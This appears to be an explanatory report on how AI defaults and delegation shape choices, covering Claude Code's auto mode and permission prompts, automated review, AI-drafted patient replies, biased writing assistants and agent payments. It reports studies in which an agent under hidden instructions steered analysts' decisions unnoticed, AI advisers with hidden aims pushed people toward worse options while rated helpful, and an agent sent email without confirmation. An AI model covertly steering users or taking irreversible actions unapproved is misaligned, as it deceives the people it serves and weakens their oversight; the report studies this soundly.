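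The programmer Simon Willison (*Simon Willison's Weblog*, 2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. Wu and colleagues' survey independently supports the claim that people approve actions out of habit, but it didn't test whether auto mode does better.

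### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action.

One reason is that people have firmer views about what the agent should do than how it should do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, programmers have a good deal of real authority over plans but mostly formal authority over commands.

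The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in for similar reasons. Of these, 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A plan lets them correct a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work. By the time a command appears, they have usually accepted its purpose, and refusing it holds up a task already under way.

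Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says users tend to be most interested in exercising judgement over the overall strategy. That may be right, but the 39% doesn't measure only scrutiny. People who ask for a plan often expect to revise it, so some rejections may just be requests for another draft.

The comparison also exaggerates how rarely people object to commands, because a task has one plan but many commands. Suppose a task produces 30 prompts and a user has a 3% chance of refusing each one. The chance that she refuses at least one is about 60%, which is higher than the 39% for plans. Refusals probably cluster among a few users and a few bad sessions, which would lower that figure. But over a whole task, users may object to commands nearly as often as they do to plans, even though they give each command much less attention.

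### What did the old default decide?

Users' preferences clearly mattered. The old default favoured human control, but many users took deliberate steps to delegate more, which we would not expect if people simply accepted whatever a company gave them.

But many of those who kept the prompts had little real control. Suppose that agents attempt 100 dangerous commands, spread evenly across sessions. If a quarter of the sessions have no prompts, users are asked about 75 of the commands. At the testers' rate, they refuse about 10, so around 90 would run even though the default put a person in charge of every decision. Standing permissions would reduce the number of refusals further.

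The users who turned off the prompts chose to delegate, although partly to escape an annoyance that the default had created. Those who approved nearly everything without reading it were also delegating, though they never chose to. If we count every session in manual mode as one in which a person kept control, we underestimate how much people had already delegated.

### What happened after the switch

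Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. The August switch covered only some plans. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide in Chinese, an update on 25 September extended the switch to all plans, though administrators can still choose a different mode for their companies. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

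Auto mode sets aside the broadest standing permissions, so users who had allowed nearly any command now have more oversight of the agent than before. Users who read every prompt before the change now have less, unless they switch back.

Vonk, who wrote *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), had already switched to auto mode in June and was happy with it. He still distinguishes the new default from his own preference, because the default also applies to people who have never thought about it. Even regular users may know little about what they have delegated. timwei used auto mode every day, but when it blocked an action one night, he realised he couldn't really explain what it was protecting him from.

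Anthropic gives no figure for the share of users who have stayed in auto mode. As with Firefox, a high figure would show little about the default's effect. Comparing new users before and after the switch would be more useful. Under the old default, about 80% of new users' sessions involved some manual approval. If new users now choose manual mode in only 5% of sessions, the default probably accounts for much of the difference. Some of the difference could also be because automated review is a better alternative than turning the prompts off, which was the main option before.

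The gradual rollout offers another test. From 14 August to 25 September, people on some plans started in auto mode while people on others still started in manual mode. Anthropic could compare how often each group switched away from its default, although the plans that got auto mode later mostly served larger companies, whose staff may have different habits and less freedom to choose a mode.

### How Codex sets its defaults

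OpenAI took a different approach with Codex. On a user's own computer, Codex works by default in a sandbox that limits what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can write only in the active workspace and has no network access. As of May 2026, Codex asked for permission when it needed to go beyond those limits, and the user reviewed those requests by default.

Users could also hand these requests to a second agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* as an alternative to both frequent human approval and no oversight. According to OpenAI, sessions with automated review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions in manual approval mode. At that rate, a programmer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see one every two days.

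*Running Codex safely* shows that OpenAI turns on automated review in its own configuration, though users had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic also uses auto mode by default internally, but now ships it to customers that way. The two companies seem to agree on what works for their own staff, yet they gave customers opposite defaults. If programmers simply followed their preferences, both companies' customers should delegate to a similar extent. Nobody seems to have published the figures that would test this, and the sandbox would complicate the comparison because it removes many prompts without handing the rest to an automated reviewer.

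### Delegation regret

An agent can do a task well and still leave the user wishing it had asked first, because it went further than she would have authorised. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this delegation regret.

Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files and send messages, for five tasks. They had it find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

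The average was 4.65 for the email, which OpenClaw sent without showing a preview, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students raised the lack of a confirmation step, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

The task with the highest stakes, checking the assignment, had the lowest score. The agent only identified the right file, and the student could verify that before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure. The email also received the lowest rating for success, at 3.70, so its quality may explain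 some of the discomfort.

The study was small, and the agent used a test email account with made-up documents. It also measured what students wanted after a single email, before they could tire of being asked. A student who wants to approve every email might stop reading them by the fortieth, as many programmers seem to do with commands.

Rare prompts about things they care about might therefore serve both groups better. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on how much independence to give coding agents, likewise found that developers don't want the same level of control over everything. It adds that they often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while,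 which makes it hard to choose well on the first day.

By default, an agent could ask for permission only before it sends a message, changes a live system or does something else that the user can't undo. We don't know whether people would read those few prompts. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so asking less often may not be enough unless the prompt also makes clear what the action will do.

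## Do AI drafts and suggestions decide what people write and choose?

Unlike an agent's commands, an AI draft has no effect until a person sends it. When the programmer in Chicago finds a reply waiting in Gmail, she can edit it or ignore it. Whether she keeps control of everything that matters depends on how much of the draft she keeps and whether reading it changed what she was going to say.

### How a draft works as a default

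Once the programmer has decided to answer, she sends the draft unless she changes it, so the draft is a default for what she says but not for whether she answers.

Keeping an AI draft takes less effort than replacing it, because sending the draft takes one tap and replacing it means composing a message. A user who keeps the draft saves the time she would need to write her own reply, minus the time she spends checking the draft. That could be half an hour for a long and delicate letter, but it is almost nothing for a short reply like "Tuesday works".

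Like other defaults, a draft can look like advice. If a clinic's software drafts "please make an appointment" in reply to a patient's question, a new doctor may assume that this is how the clinic answers such questions.

Drafts also anchor people, pulling their judgement towards the first figure or proposal they see. Unlike effort, anchoring can affect people who rewrite the draft. Experience may not protect them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, though the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

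To find out how far AI drafts decide what people write, we need to know how often people use the drafts, how much they edit them and how many of the errors they catch. A doctor who discards 80 of 100 drafts may seem hard to influence but still miss a wrong dose in one of the 20 she uses.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, because their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, which button she clicks and when she sends the reply.

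*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023. One AI model sorted each patient message into a category, such as test results or medications. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last visit. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with one button to start with the draft and another to start a blank reply.

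This is close to an active choice. Over five weeks, the 162 clinicians used the draft for an average of 20% of the replies where one was available. Those who answered more messages tended to use drafts less, so by my calculation clinicians started from the draft in about 14% of such replies overall. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, compared with 15% for doctors and advanced practitioners.

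These figures support the view that clinicians chose by preference, because most wrote their own replies when both options took one click. If the software had put the draft straight into the reply box, more of them might have kept it.

Drafts could also save doctors little effort. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied 52 doctors in San Diego who volunteered to try drafts. Before the trial, they typically took about 70 seconds to write a reply of 40 or 50 words. A draft could save them a minute at most, and they had to read it first.

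Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly chose 25 of the volunteers to get drafts immediately, and the other 27 got them three weeks later. They also used 70 other doctors as an additional comparison. With drafts available, doctors spent 22% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 18% longer. The time they spent replying did not clearly change.

The Stanford clinicians didn't save time either, but they reported less mental effort (down from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale) and less exhaustion. Only 73 completed both surveys and the study had no comparison group, so the drafts may not have caused the improvement. Still, editing a draft may feel easier than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long.

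Use varied widely in later pilots. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a 2025 study of 75 professionals in New York, found 19% use. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved its instructions to the model. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review by Wang and Wang (2026), includes a longer pilot that found 38% use and an average saving of 13 seconds. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3.

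*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports the highest figure, from a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words. People may therefore send most of a draft unchanged once they accept it, though they also choose the drafts that need the least work.

Better drafts would probably increase use. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, whose record software many hospitals use, scored 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two other systems, built on AI models from 2025, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need less editing. The low use in the early pilots may therefore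 be due more to poor drafts than to a lasting preference among doctors for writing their own replies.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

Some doctors edit AI drafts carefully. In an example from Tai-Seale and colleagues, the draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept a friendly sentence about the patient's knee but replaced the advice. She wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that she should examine the elbow first.

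By default, the software also added a line to each reply stating that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" the automatically generated text, so the line would appear even if the doctor had barely glanced at the draft.

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston first wrote their own answers to invented patient questions, then edited GPT-4's drafts into replies they would be willing to send. Their own answers averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160.

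The edited replies resembled the drafts in content as well as length. Compared with the doctors' own answers, the drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell patients to come in. Two doctors answering the same question without a draft agreed on the content little more than chance would predict (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement rose to 0.52 when they edited the same draft.

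More consistent advice might be good for patients, but a second opinion is worth less if two doctors agree only because they started from the same draft. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient rather than using its draft to express their own. However, these doctors had to work from the draft, whereas those at Stanford could start from a blank reply.

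The doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts they assessed could cause severe harm if sent unedited, usually because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch such problems. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox in which four drafts contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

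This is consistent with the low use in real clinics. A doctor can quickly reject a draft that is too long or sounds wrong. To catch an error in a draft that reads well, she has to compare it with the patient's record, and rejecting other drafts for their tone doesn't make her better at that.

Suppose doctors receive 1,000 drafts, of which 7% contain a dangerous error. If they use 20% of the drafts, chosen without regard to the errors, 14 of those will be dangerous. If they miss two thirds of the errors, about 9 reach patients. Now suppose a better model cuts dangerous errors to 3% and doctors, who like the new drafts, use 60% of them. They now use 18 dangerous drafts and, if they still miss two thirds of the errors, 12 reach patients, so more patients are at risk even though the drafts have improved. In practice doctors probably discard some dangerous drafts, which would lower both totals,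 but low use offers some protection, which could disappear as drafts get better.

Checking can work well when people have something to check against. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools that write up medical appointments, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who was at the appointment can compare the note with what was said. Even then, according to the review, omissions may be hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong.

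Wang and Wang point out that a low edit rate may mean either that the drafts are good or that the review was superficial. A high approval rate for an agent's commands is just as hard to interpret.

### Suggestions that change opinions

Doctors receive AI drafts as complete messages. Many other writing tools suggest the next few words as a person types, so a suggestion may appear before they have worked out what they think.

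In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone, and an assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction.

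The participants' own opinions also moved towards the assistant's side in a survey they took after writing their posts. Effort could by itself explain the effect on the posts, since accepting a sentence is easier than inventing one. It is less likely to explain the survey answers, because the participants had no post left to finish.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. They also showed some participants similar arguments as ordinary text. Reading this text changed opinions less than using the writing assistant did, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. People may come to believe an argument partly because they have just written it.

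Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. A warning might make a person look for false statements, but a one-sided set of reasonable suggestions may contain none. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people finished writing, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

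AI suggestions can influence writing without favouring any side. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics such as their favourite food or festival. The assistant tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. With its help, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, while the Americans saved more time. An Indian writer who wanted to keep her own style had to reject or correct more suggestions than an American did, so opting out took her more effort.

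### Completions in code

Programmers had AI suggestions before most office workers did. As they type, the editor suggests the next piece of code in grey. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type dismisses it. The default is therefore to reject the suggestion, although the programmer has already read it.

*Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at ZoomInfo, a business data company, accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines. A company can raise acceptance rates without changing anyone's preferences. In September 2025, the makers of the code editor Cursor announced a new completion model, trained partly to recognize when to show no suggestion, that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

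Accepting a suggestion also doesn't mean the programmer keeps it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) checked at intervals up to ten minutes after acceptance whether the code remained unchanged or nearly unchanged. The share of suggestions programmers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than the share that lasted. Programmers seem to value code they soon rewrite, presumably because it gives them somewhere to start. This fits the view that completions help programmers rather than decide for them, but ten minutes is too short to show whether anyone later found a mistake, or whether the first suggestion determined how the programmer approached the problem.

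AI agents now take on whole tasks, so people have more to check at once. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

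### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An expert who knows the right answer can catch an agent's mistake, but many professional decisions have more than one reasonable answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested who makes those decisions.

They recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what effect something had. Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

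| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

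On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make the recommendation it favoured, and 23 points more likely to recommend something at odds with their own estimate if the agent favoured it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study could detect only large effects here, because each analyst made a single recommendation and four analytical decisions.

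The agent probably influenced the recommendation indirectly. Its assigned sides on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. For example, an analyst may find that the programme works if she measures yield per hectare, but not if she measures yield per unit of cost. Such choices may leave her little to decide when she writes her recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

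Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of their choices, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. I agree, though the 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because the researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, and people usually do that by giving reasons without saying who suggested them. An analyst who learned a good argument from a colleague might not mention the colleague either.

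### Persuaded, or just going along?

Someone may follow an agent's suggestion because the agent's argument persuaded her, or because she had no view and the suggestion was already there. In the second case, the suggestion worked as a default.

KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks like passive acceptance. But passive acceptance can't fully explain why analysts followed the agent in 86% of decisions overall. Even if they followed it in all of that 39%, they must also have followed it in about 77% of the remaining decisions.

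Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more than when it agreed. Defaults work mainly on people who haven't made up their minds, so this looks more like persuasion, or giving in to avoid an argument, than a default effect. The figure probably rests on few cases. If analysts spoke first in 23% of the 200 decisions and the agent disagreed half the time, there were only about 23 disagreements.

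The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The results might have been different if it had given the best case for both options or asked for the analyst's view first. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest both changes, which belong to a wider group of designs that make people think before they see an answer.

The experiment has other limits. Claude Code had instructions to take a side, which it wouldn't normally have. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Someone who had spent a decade evaluating farm programmes might have had firmer views on what to measure. The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results only after 17 participants had started.

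### When neither option is wrong

The usual measure of overreliance, how often people accept wrong advice, doesn't work here because both options were defensible. An analyst who always followed the agent made no mistake, and may have done well to use it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, analyses done without AI took a median of 90 minutes and 55% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 65 minutes and 6% with AI.

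An analyst who sees the agent write better code than she does has a reason to trust it, and may extend that trust to questions of judgement where coding skill doesn't determine the answer. If she has no preference between two options, she loses nothing by accepting the agent's choice. We can't tell from the coin flips how many of the analysts had no preference.

The influence of AI advice is easier to judge when one option is better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be the best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, yet more than three quarters of participants called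 them helpful. Participants' satisfaction gave no sign that they had come to prefer something worse for their own situation.

With the analysts, the harm could come from many people following the same agent. According to KIberblick, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no instructions. Suppose two analysts at different firms study the same programme and make four analytical decisions, each between two options that they would be equally likely to choose if working alone. They would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If each follows the same agent's preferences 86% of the time, that rises to 33%. Anyone comparing their reports might take the agreement as confirmation, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would find nothing to correct.

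## Does easier payment raise spending, and what changes when an AI agent pays?

Shoppers who follow an AI agent's advice spend money, which most people find slightly unpleasant. Psychologists call this discomfort the pain of paying. This friction can protect people by making them ask whether they want something enough to pay for it.

*The pains and pleasures of pricing*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, illustrates the pain of paying with two dinners. The food and company are equally good at both, but one is the most expensive meal you have ever paid for and the other is on an expense account. If you enjoy the first dinner less, the difference is the pain of paying.

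Payment technology reduces the pain of paying in two ways. A credit card delays payment, so a shopper can take a jacket home today and get the bill weeks later, mixed in with other purchases. Stored card details and one-click buttons remove steps, including the page where the shopper sees the total and confirms the order. That page may be an undecided shopper's only chance to review the purchase, though it is a nuisance to someone who has already decided.

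### Do people spend more with a card?

The slides describe an experiment that Prelec and Simester published in 2001. Business students at MIT bid in a sealed auction for two tickets to a Boston Celtics basketball game. The highest bidder would pay only the second-highest bid, so it made sense for students to bid exactly what the tickets were worth to them. Half thought they would have to pay in cash within 24 hours, and half by credit card.

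The average bid was $29 for cash and $61 for cards. Among the top fifth of bids, the averages were $53 for cash and $142 for cards. The convenience of credit can't easily explain the gap, because hardly anyone who would bid both of those amounts would also accept a $142 charge on her card in return for $53 in cash, an example given in the slides.

A second auction, for a restaurant dinner worth up to $160, gave a less clear result. Some students marked their bids with any four characters they liked, and others used digits from their credit card. Among students who chose their own characters, those paying by card bid 13% less than those paying cash, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who used card digits, those paying by card bid 36% more than those paying cash. But most of this change came from the cash bidders, who bid about $24 less when they had to use their card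 digits, while card bidders bid only $5 more. If thinking about a card mainly makes people spend more freely, the card bids should have risen more.

Later research found smaller effects. *A replication study of the credit card effect on spending behavior* compared cash, credit cards and mobile payments in three online studies and one laboratory study, with 692 participants in total. Cards did not increase what people were willing to pay or the value of their baskets.

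Schomburgk, Belli and Hoffmann (2024), in *Less cash, more splash*, pooled 392 estimates from 71 papers and found that people spent 0.135 standard deviations more when they paid by cashless methods. If shoppers' bills typically vary by about $30 around the average, that is an extra $4. The effect has weakened over the years, perhaps because people have got used to them. It was larger for purchases that show off status and close to zero for tips and donations.

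The meta-analysis also casts some doubt on the usual explanation, that cashless payment raises spending by dulling the pain of paying. If that is right, the effect should be larger when the bill comes later, or when the payment looks less like handing over money. Neither feature made a clear difference on its own. When a payment method had both, people appeared to spend less than with cash, but that result comes from only five estimates.

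*Neural mechanisms of credit card spending* (2021) considers a different explanation, that cards increase the urge to buy rather than weaken restraint. If paying normally restrains spending, an agent that pays by itself removes what is left of that restraint. But because the agent pays out of sight, it might also remove a temptation if seeing a card makes people want to buy.

Mobile payment could still matter in total even if its effect on each purchase is small. In Michigan Public's *Using your phone to pay is convenient* (2024), Xu, a researcher who studied customers of a Chinese bank, estimates that frictionless payment accounts for about 4.5% of credit card use in the United States and $50 billion of American card debt. The debt figure depends on the assumptions that Americans respond as the Chinese customers did and that debt rises in proportion to spending.

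### What one-click buying did at one shop

Removing steps from an online purchase is closer to what an AI agent does than replacing banknotes with a card. Amazon's American patent on one-click buying, which lasted until September 2017, did not apply in Asia, where a clothing and shoe retailer introduced the feature in January 2017. In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2020) studied 977 of the retailer's customers who signed up for it.

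In the year before signing up, these customers spent $14.98 a month at the online shop, compared with $6.21 for customers who never signed up. People who shop a lot gain the most from a faster checkout, so simply comparing the two groups would count spending that would have happened anyway as an effect of the button.

Unal and Park therefore tried to match each adopter with a similar customer among the 17,229 who hadn't signed up, based on past spending, website visits, age, region and other details. This gave them 801 pairs. Adopters' spending rose by 17.4% over the following 12 months relative to that of their matches. The increase was 29.7% in the first three months, so the effect shrank over time.

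Matching can't account for reasons for signing up that don't appear in the data. For example, someone who is about to have a baby may sign up because she expects to order more. To reduce this problem, Unal and Park also compared early adopters with people who signed up later in the same year and so presumably had similar tastes. The three-month increase was almost the same, at 28.4%. This eases the concern that different kinds of people sign up, but it does less to address timing, since people may sign up just as their shopping picks up.

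*One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study* (Lee, 2023) summarises the published version of the study, which estimates the increase at 28.5% over 15 months. The difference between the versions suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. The estimate also covers only one retailer, and some of the extra money may have come from its competitors, in which case customers' total spending rose by less.

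After adopting one-click buying, customers returned only 1.4% more products, and the proportion they returned rose by only 0.8%. If one-click buying worked by removing a pause, people should regret more of their purchases, and we would expect returns to rise further. Adopters also used the one-click button for only 51% of their later orders. Unal and Park think the easier checkout made people enjoy the shop more, so they visited more often and looked at more pages. That may be right, but returns are an incomplete measure of regret, because many people keep things they wish they hadn't bought.

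### Paying for what you no longer want

With a one-click purchase the shopper at least has to click. A subscription renews unless she cancels, so each month's payment is a default.

Expiring bank cards are an unusually good test of how much this matters. A subscriber who does nothing keeps paying until her card is replaced. She then usually has to give the service her new details, or the subscription ends.

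In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large American card network to follow subscribers to ten services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. The share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by 8 in each of the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon recovered completely, so people hadn't simply moved all their spending to another card.

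Some of these people may have wanted to stay but never entered the new number. Of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, about a fifth later came back. But the fall at most of the services was large enough to suggest that many subscribers had been paying for something they would have dropped if asked.

Einav and colleagues fitted two models to the data, because inattention and the effort of cancelling would produce the same pattern. If the cause is inattention, subscribers have on average an 18% chance of considering the subscription in a given month. At that rate, about 30% would go six months without thinking about it. Inertia then raises the services' revenue by an average of 87%, ranging from 14% to 230%. If the cause is effort, the average increase is 120%. Both estimates assume the same people would subscribe either way, although people who expect to forget may avoid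 signing up.

Requiring subscribers to make an active choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more than effort, but say the evidence is circumstantial.

### Amazon's four-page exit

Companies can add effort on purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) sued Amazon, alleging that it signed people up for Prime, its paid membership programme, without their consent and then obstructed those who tried to leave. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Quartz reports that, according to the complaint, joining Prime took one or two clicks, while leaving took six clicks through four pages with fifteen options.

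Vice cites internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, according to which Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. This simple before-and-after comparison gives a rough idea of the extra pages' effect. The pages could only stop people who had already remembered Prime and tried to cancel. The replaced cards also affected people who had forgotten they were paying, which may be why the change there was much larger.

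Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, which the FTC describes as a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion* (Smith, 2025) reports that the company said it had always followed the law. Because Amazon settled, no trial tested the claim that it had acted deceptively.

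### Six steps in an agent's purchase

Suppose the programmer in Chicago asks an AI agent to buy her a rain jacket. The purchase has six steps, and she could hand over any of them.

1. **Instruction.** She writes "a waterproof jacket, under $120". She doesn't mention that she dislikes yellow or would happily wait for a sale, so the agent has to fill in the rest.
2. **Search.** The agent decides which shops to look at and how many.
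3. **Selection.** It narrows the results to a few jackets or to one. If it shows her only one, that jacket is the default in much the same way as a drafted email.
4. **Authorization.** Somebody or something agrees to this jacket at this price.
5. **Payment.** The agent or the shop charges her card.
6. **Return.** If the jacket doesn't fit, she or the agent has to send it back before the deadline. Doing nothing means keeping it.

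The fourth step determines whether any pause remains. If she approves each basket, she sees the jacket and the total before she pays. If she instead gives the agent a standing mandate, which authorises it in advance to buy within certain limits, she first sees the jacket when it arrives and can refuse it only by returning it.

Payment companies have designed systems for agents to buy things both when the customer is present and when she is not. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, sets technical rules for proving that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. When she is present, she digitally signs a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items and price. When she is not, the agent relies on an "intent mandate" she signed earlier, with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol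 in the same month. In the version that launched with ChatGPT, the shopper confirmed each purchase, and the payment credential worked only for a set amount at one merchant. The Visa and Mastercard programmes, announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a stand-in that can be tied to a particular agent and to limits set by the cardholder.

A spending limit and an approval screen control different things. Suppose an agent proposes ten $20 purchases in a month, and the programmer would want six of them if she thought about it. She might read every request carefully, or she might approve most of them with little thought and refuse only 14% of the unwanted ones, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

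| Arrangement | Unwanted purchases, on average | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each basket, reads carefully | 0 | $120 |
| Approves each basket, mostly by habit | 3.4 | $189 |
| Standing mandate, $200 limit | 4 | $200 |
| Standing mandate, $120 limit | 2.4 | $120 |

Habitual approval saves her only $11 compared with the loose mandate. The tighter mandate gets the total exactly right, but it stops the agent after six purchases regardless of what they are, so she misses about 2.4 things she wanted. A limit works best if the agent knows her priorities.

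The limit could also change how the spending feels. In a survey on the MIT slides, 63% of people preferred to pay for a $1,200 holiday in instalments before the trip rather than after it, presumably because a holiday already paid for feels free. The slides suggest that money set aside for a purpose works similarly. A programmer who allows an agent $200 a month may feel the pain of paying once, when she sets the limit, and then treat the $200 as already spent.

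As with a subscription, an agent whose mandate runs until the user cancels it will keep buying after her needs change. If the mandate expired every six months, she would have to decide whether to renew it, as subscribers do when their cards are replaced.

### What shoppers can use in late 2026

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the most prominent attempt to put payment inside a chatbot, did not last. It launched in the United States in September 2025, starting with Etsy and Shopify, a provider of online shop software, and let people pay without leaving ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was moving away from it, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Few sellers had joined, and Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools.

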